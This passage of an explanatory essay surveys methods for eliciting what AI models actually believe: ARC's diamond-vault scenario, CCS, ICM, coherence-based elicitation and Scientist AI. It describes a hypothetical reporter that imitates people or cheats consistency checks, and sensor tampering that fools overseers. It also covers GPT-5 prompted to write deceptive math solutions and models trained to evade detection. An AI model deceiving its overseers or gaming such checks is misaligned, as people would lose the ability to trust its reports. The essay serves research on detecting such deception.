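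Under these plans, the screen shows a safe diamond about half the time. A human simulator explains each such picture as people would, by either a rescue or tampering, which people think equally likely, and almost never by both. Over many runs, it reports a rescue in about 25 percent of cases, tampering in another 25 percent, and both in well under 1 percent. If the two events were independent, they would coincide in about 6 percent of cases. A direct translator reports tampering in 49 percent, a rescue in 1 percent, and both in about 0.5 percent, as expected for independent events. Nothing in the vault makes a rescue prevent tampering, so even people who have never heard of the memory trick could notice that the simulator's answers are odd.

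The counterexample is a reporter that learns to look consistent. It starts from the simulator's answers, searches for correlations that would expose it, and changes some answers to cancel them. To choose the changes, it must determine whether people expect the diamond to look safe too often or too rarely. If that required running the whole predictor many times, honest translation might take less computation. But the reporter could find the same errors using a model only twice the size of the people's own. If the predictor is a trillion times larger than the people's model, cheating takes much less computation than honest translation.

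Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some way for a reporter to cheat consistency checks. If there weren't, they argue, the checks alone would be enough to identify the truth. In practice, choosing between several consistent stories seems to require an inductive bias, a preference among hypotheses that fit the data equally well, such as expecting simple models that worked in the past to keep working. They don't consider this argument conclusive, because if people compare randomly chosen sets of inputs, a dishonest reporter can't determine which of its other answers a given answer has to match, and answering honestly may be the easiest way to pass.

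### Contrast-consistent search

A year later, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried a much simpler consistency check on real language models. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses no labels at all. It turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No," and records the network's internal activity for each version. A linear probe converts the activity into a probability that the statement is true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "yes" version and p⁻ the probability for the "no" version, training minimizes the average over all questions of

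(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalizes indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.8, which are inconsistent, give 1.13.

A probe could also get a perfect score by detecting whether the last word is "Yes" or "No." To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activity of all the "yes" versions from each of them, and did the same for the "no" versions. Swapping the ends of the probe's scale also leaves the loss almost unchanged, so the loss can't be used to tell which end means "true." They scored each probe both ways and kept the better result.

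On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across five models. Asking the same models directly, with a correction for any bias toward one answer, gave 67.2 percent. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 percent, so CCS missed much of the information in the models' activity.

CCS was promising because it might still work when a model's answers were false. The researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, which cut one model's accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS's accuracy stayed at about 83 percent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the model. The unusual prompt may have disrupted the model's answers without leading it to output anything it represented as false.

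One of the paper's own comparisons casts doubt on the idea that CCS works because truth obeys rules that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy." The researchers also used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique, to find the direction in which the differences in activity between the two versions of each question varied most. PCA doesn't use the rules of probability, yet it reached 70.1 percent accuracy.

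### Other features that obey the rules

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. Suppose questions are sorted into two groups by any rule, such as whether they contain an even number of letters. If the probe gives the "yes" version a probability of 1 and the "no" version 0 for questions in the first group, and the reverse for the second, then each pair of probabilities adds up to one and none is undecided, so the loss is exactly zero. A thousand questions can be sorted in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, and all of them give zero loss, because the loss compares each answer only with its own negation.

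A second theorem covers probes whose probabilities fall between 0 and 1. You can reverse such a probe's answers to any questions you choose by replacing each probability p for those questions with 1 − p. The new probe has the same loss as the old one, once a small correction makes the loss symmetrical.

These proofs don't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express it. Most of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sortings have no simple relation to a network's activity. Restricting the method to linear probes is a strong simplicity bias that leaves only the features the network represents in a simple form. We need experiments to tell whether the feature CCS finds is truth.

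Farquhar and colleagues randomly added the word "Banana" to half of a set of movie reviews and "Shed" to the other half. They then applied CCS to a model with 70 billion parameters, using questions about whether each review was positive. Accuracy fell to chance, 50 percent, and many of the probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. A probe trained on correct labels still did well, so the model hadn't lost the information about sentiment.

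A more realistic test added the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random, to the text around each review. The probes learned her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This looks like a human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might have detected only whether two words matched, since the prompt contained Alice's word, "positive" or "negative," and ended with one of the same two words.

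Their third test avoided this by never stating Alice's opinion on the text being classified. In the prompt's examples, Alice classified texts by topic but always answered wrongly about companies, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave the answer Alice would have given. PCA mostly gave the right answer, although a PCA plot of the network's activity also showed separate clusters for Alice's answers.

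Farquhar and colleagues doubt that only a few features behave like truth. To predict text from the internet, a model benefits from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs may be about as consistent as the model's own. If the list of features were short, people could choose the right one with a few labels. Three well-chosen yes-or-no labels would be enough for a list of eight. But the vault's owner would struggle even with a list of two if it contained the model's own view and that of a well-informed guard. Only labels for cases in which the guard is wrong could separate the two, and the owner usually can't recognize those cases.

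### Labels that predict one another

A stronger check would compare answers to different questions. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, does this with the model's predictions instead of a probe. The aim is to label a whole set of claims "true" or "false" without any outside answers. ICM gives each possible set of labels a score:

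score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The probabilities come from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. The model is given all the other claims with their labels and predicts the missing label. A high score suggests the labels follow a single rule the model can recognize. The number α sets how much this score counts compared with contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to one arithmetic problem "true." Without the contradiction term, labeling everything "true" can score very well.

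There are far too many sets of labels to try them all. ICM starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps every change that raises the score and, to avoid getting stuck, some that lower it, but it becomes less likely to keep the latter as the search goes on. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61 percent chance of being kept at the starting "temperature" of 10, and an 8 percent chance once the temperature has fallen to 2.

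The researchers then trained the model on its own labels and tested it on new examples. The table compares its accuracy with that of other methods.

| Task | Trained on correct labels | Trained on crowd workers' labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a math problem correct? | 78.1% | – | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | – | 90.9% | 63.0% |
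| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | – | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | – | 79.7% | – |

On the last task, people guessed right only about 60 percent of the time, so the model's own labels were much better than human labels would have been. The results were so good that the researchers suspected the correct answers had leaked, so they removed those answers from the files and ran everything again. One of them also replicated the findings with different code and a different model.

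They also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another AI model graded the replies. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with professional human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety but lower scores on mathematics and code.

ICM fails when the model doesn't already have the concept people want. The researchers made pairs of poems and counted the one that mentioned the sun as better, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. Labels based on the sun would have been perfectly consistent, but nothing led the model to connect the sun with quality.

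In another test, Wen and colleagues added random errors to correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models prompted with ICM's labels did better than models prompted with these. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task more closely. If so, ICM's mistakes aren't random and may follow from the model's concept of a correct answer. Someone trying to elicit a model's beliefs should want this, but it also means that more searching won't remove the errors in those beliefs.

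ICM is less prone than CCS to confusing truth with its opposite, because its labels are the words "true" and "false," which appear many millions of times in the pretraining data. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, the search usually recovered, with only a moderate drop in accuracy. This recovery probably comes from what the model learned in pretraining about how people use the two words, because the contradiction rule is too weak for logical consistency to explain it.

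### Coherence as description length

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) connects this kind of method to simplicity. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model gives to the whole set. This equals the log probability of the first answer, plus that of the second given the first, and so on. With its sign reversed, the total is the number of bits needed to describe the answers in a code defined by the pretrained model. The most coherent set is therefore the one with the shortest description in that code.

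In their example, 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70 percent never use it. Half of them put mustard on burgers and, independently, half put ketchup on fries, while the rest use something else. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are therefore each chosen by 35 percent of people, which makes each more popular than mayonnaise. But "mayonnaise on both" has a probability of 0.3 and takes 1.7 bits, while "mustard on burgers, ketchup on fries" has a probability of 0.175 and takes 2.5 bits. The most coherent pair of answers therefore isn't made up of the most probable individual answers.

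Unlike ICM's score, coherence in this sense depends on how probable the whole set of claims is, which matters for false stories. Suppose one person in a thousand puts honey on both foods, and nobody puts honey on only one. Each honey answer then makes the other certain, so the pair gets the best possible score for mutual prediction, the same as mayonnaise. But the pair's description length is about ten bits, because the first honey answer is improbable. Similarly, the claims in a tightly knit conspiracy theory predict one another very well once you accept one of them, but a measure based on the probability of the whole set also counts how improbable that first claim is.

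Qiu and colleagues interpret several existing methods as searches for coherent answers. One simple search picks a question at random, draws a new answer given the current answers to all the others, and repeats. When two copies of a model argue opposite sides and each keeps revising its argument in reply to the other, they are running this search with only two questions.

The theory's main guarantee concerns answers that people have partly checked. Suppose that N questions, drawn at random from the full set, have correct labels. If a set of answers takes B bits to describe, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

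|accuracy on all questions − accuracy on the labeled ones| ≤ √((2B + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / (2N))

This bound holds for every possible set of answers at once, so it still applies after someone has searched for the best set. With B = 200 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 400 + 1.4 + 4.3, or about 405.8. The gap is then at most 0.45 with 1,000 labels and 0.14 with 10,000. If the answers agree with 95 percent of the labels, their accuracy on all the questions is at least 50 percent with 1,000 labels and 81 percent with 10,000.

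The bound is the same for a true set of answers and a false one if each takes 200 bits to describe. Only labels can distinguish them, and without labels the bound implies nothing about accuracy. Few sets of answers have short descriptions, so coherence helps for the same reason that small classes help in learning theory.

For the vault, the labeled questions can't be "drawn at random from the full set," because people can label only the questions they can answer. If 1 percent of questions involve tampering that nobody can detect, no number of labels for the other 99 percent will reveal how the reporter does on that 1 percent.

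Truth can also come from the pretrained model. Qiu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a lower limit on accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the data, and they argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation of that process. They note that this result applies only to very unlucky samples, and that a method with the best guaranteed minimum may do worse than others in typical cases. They haven't directly compared their method with other ways of favoring simple answers.

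They also say their method wouldn't settle on a conspiracy theory, because most such theories contradict the model's training data and therefore have long descriptions. They leave open whether the data are always enough to single out the best set of beliefs. Their argument works for fringe beliefs but is weaker for a false belief that most writers share, because that belief would have a short description in the language the model has learned. Krestnikov's small networks, for example, did not favor correct mathematics over an equally common false rule.

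### Experiments on coherent answers

One of Qiu's experiments tested whether coherence can expose deception. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related math problems, as well as deceptive ones meant to be wrong but convincing. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, far too weak to follow the mathematics, then assigned probabilities to the solutions. It gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities when it assessed each solution separately. But when the researchers measured how much more probable the solutions were together than separately, the honest ones scored higher.

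This measure is the logarithm of Shogenji's coherence measure, computed with the tiny model's probabilities. The result suggests that false solutions to related problems are hard to make consistent with one another, even for a writer who is good at making each one persuasive. But GPT-5 was trying to make the solutions convincing, not mutually coherent. Qiu and colleagues say that being plausible across many related contexts "is equivalent to actually being truthful." This claim goes well beyond the evidence and conflicts with the impossibility results on coherence. They acknowledge that the method might not catch deception that arises naturally or deception by a model trained to evade the method.

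In another experiment, a model with one billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 grade-school math problems. Over 40 rounds, its average accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent. Accuracy on problems outside the set also rose, from roughly 30 to 40 percent. The peaks of individual runs averaged 45.9 percent and came around round 20, after which the runs lost some of the gain. Those peaks are partly luck, since accuracy fluctuates in every run. But the researchers also saw answers become unnatural after many rounds, and early versions of the search sometimes collapsed into a narrow set of coherent but poor answers. They recommend stopping early, but knowing when to stop requires a measure of accuracy other than coherence.

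### Tests with more tempting features

Most of these successes come from datasets in which truth is the most noticeable difference between the claims. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder datasets for *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested CCS, PCA and a method related to ICM that uses less compute. This method labels examples by prompting the model several times with its own earlier labels. Previous work had found its labels about as accurate as ICM's, but the team didn't test ICM itself. They also tested probes trained on easy questions with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger.

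First, they added distracting features to pairs of math solutions, one correct and one incorrect. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points with extra punctuation and less than two with a change of grammatical tense. The methods were therefore generally more vulnerable to a stated opinion than to changes in punctuation or tense.

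A more natural test used political statements, each labeled for whether it was accurate and for which side it favored, with the two labels unrelated. Every method mostly identified political leaning when the prompt asked about it, but when the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly all of them still gave answers that matched leaning better. The only exceptions combined many PCA directions. Even probes trained on known truths about numbers matched leaning better, so some correct labels from an easier subject weren't enough to make a method track accuracy.

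The second difficulty was an unbalanced set of examples. Someone looking for malicious code, for instance, may have thousands of safe scripts and hardly any dangerous ones. When 99 or 100 percent of the training scripts were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. In a larger model, a probe trained only on the easy questions about numbers reached 0.87. On math problems, though, CCS did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, which surprised the researchers.

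They also mixed math solutions with political value judgments that have no agreed answer. A good method should be confident about the math and undecided about the politics, but all the methods were roughly equally confident about both. A loss like CCS's encourages this, because it penalizes a probability of 0.5 whether or not the question has an answer.

Canavan and colleagues tried combining unsupervised methods with the easy labels, and combining many unsupervised probes in the hope that at least one tracked truth. Both helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. The researchers tested only a few models and no method that retrains the whole network, but their warning about silent failure applies more widely. People need these methods most when they have no correct answers, and then nobody finds out if a method has learned political leaning instead of truth, because its labels are still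 consistent.

### Explaining what people say

A different approach treats human statements as evidence rather than as labels. In 2025, the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that a claim is true. If the data include someone's statement that a drug is safe, the theories have to explain why the person said so. The drug's actual safety is a latent variable that may be part of the explanation, along with the person's knowledge, motives and mistakes. The system would give more weight to compact theories.

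Compactness could help with conflicting statements. Suppose ten people each give a yes-or-no opinion on the same 100 questions. Storing the 1,000 opinions separately takes 1,000 bits. Suppose instead that each question has a hidden answer, which each person independently reports correctly 90 percent of the time. The hidden answers take 100 bits, and each opinion then takes an average of 0.47 bits, for a total of about 569. This shorter theory explains the disagreements as errors about a common fact, and we can use it to infer that fact even when some of the people are wrong.

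But the compact theory needs only a variable that explains what people say. If all ten learned the same myth at school, the hidden answer that best explains their opinions is the myth. Adding a second variable for the truth would make the theory longer without explaining the opinions any better. The extra bits are justified only if the data also include something that depends on the truth, such as measurements that contradict the myth. The proposal therefore relies on the system having enough evidence of other kinds, just as the detectives needed witnesses who hadn't copied one another.

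It also assumes that the system answers from the variable for the diamond's position rather than the one for the guards' belief about it. Keeping "the diamond is there" separate from "a guard says the diamond is there" in the training data helps, because the system then has different sentences for the two. But something must still connect the first sentence to whether the diamond is actually there. People could mark some claims, such as proofs and instrument readings, as verified. But those are claims people can check, so a system could learn that "verified" means whatever a careful inspector would accept.

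The remaining assumption is about computation. As with Solomonoff induction, no computer can weigh all the possible theories exactly, so a trained network would have to approximate the result. People could find and correct its errors on questions with known answers. On a question that nobody can check, a confident wrong answer might come from a false theory that is shorter than the true one, or from a poor approximation that missed the true theory. The owner of the vault could not tell which.
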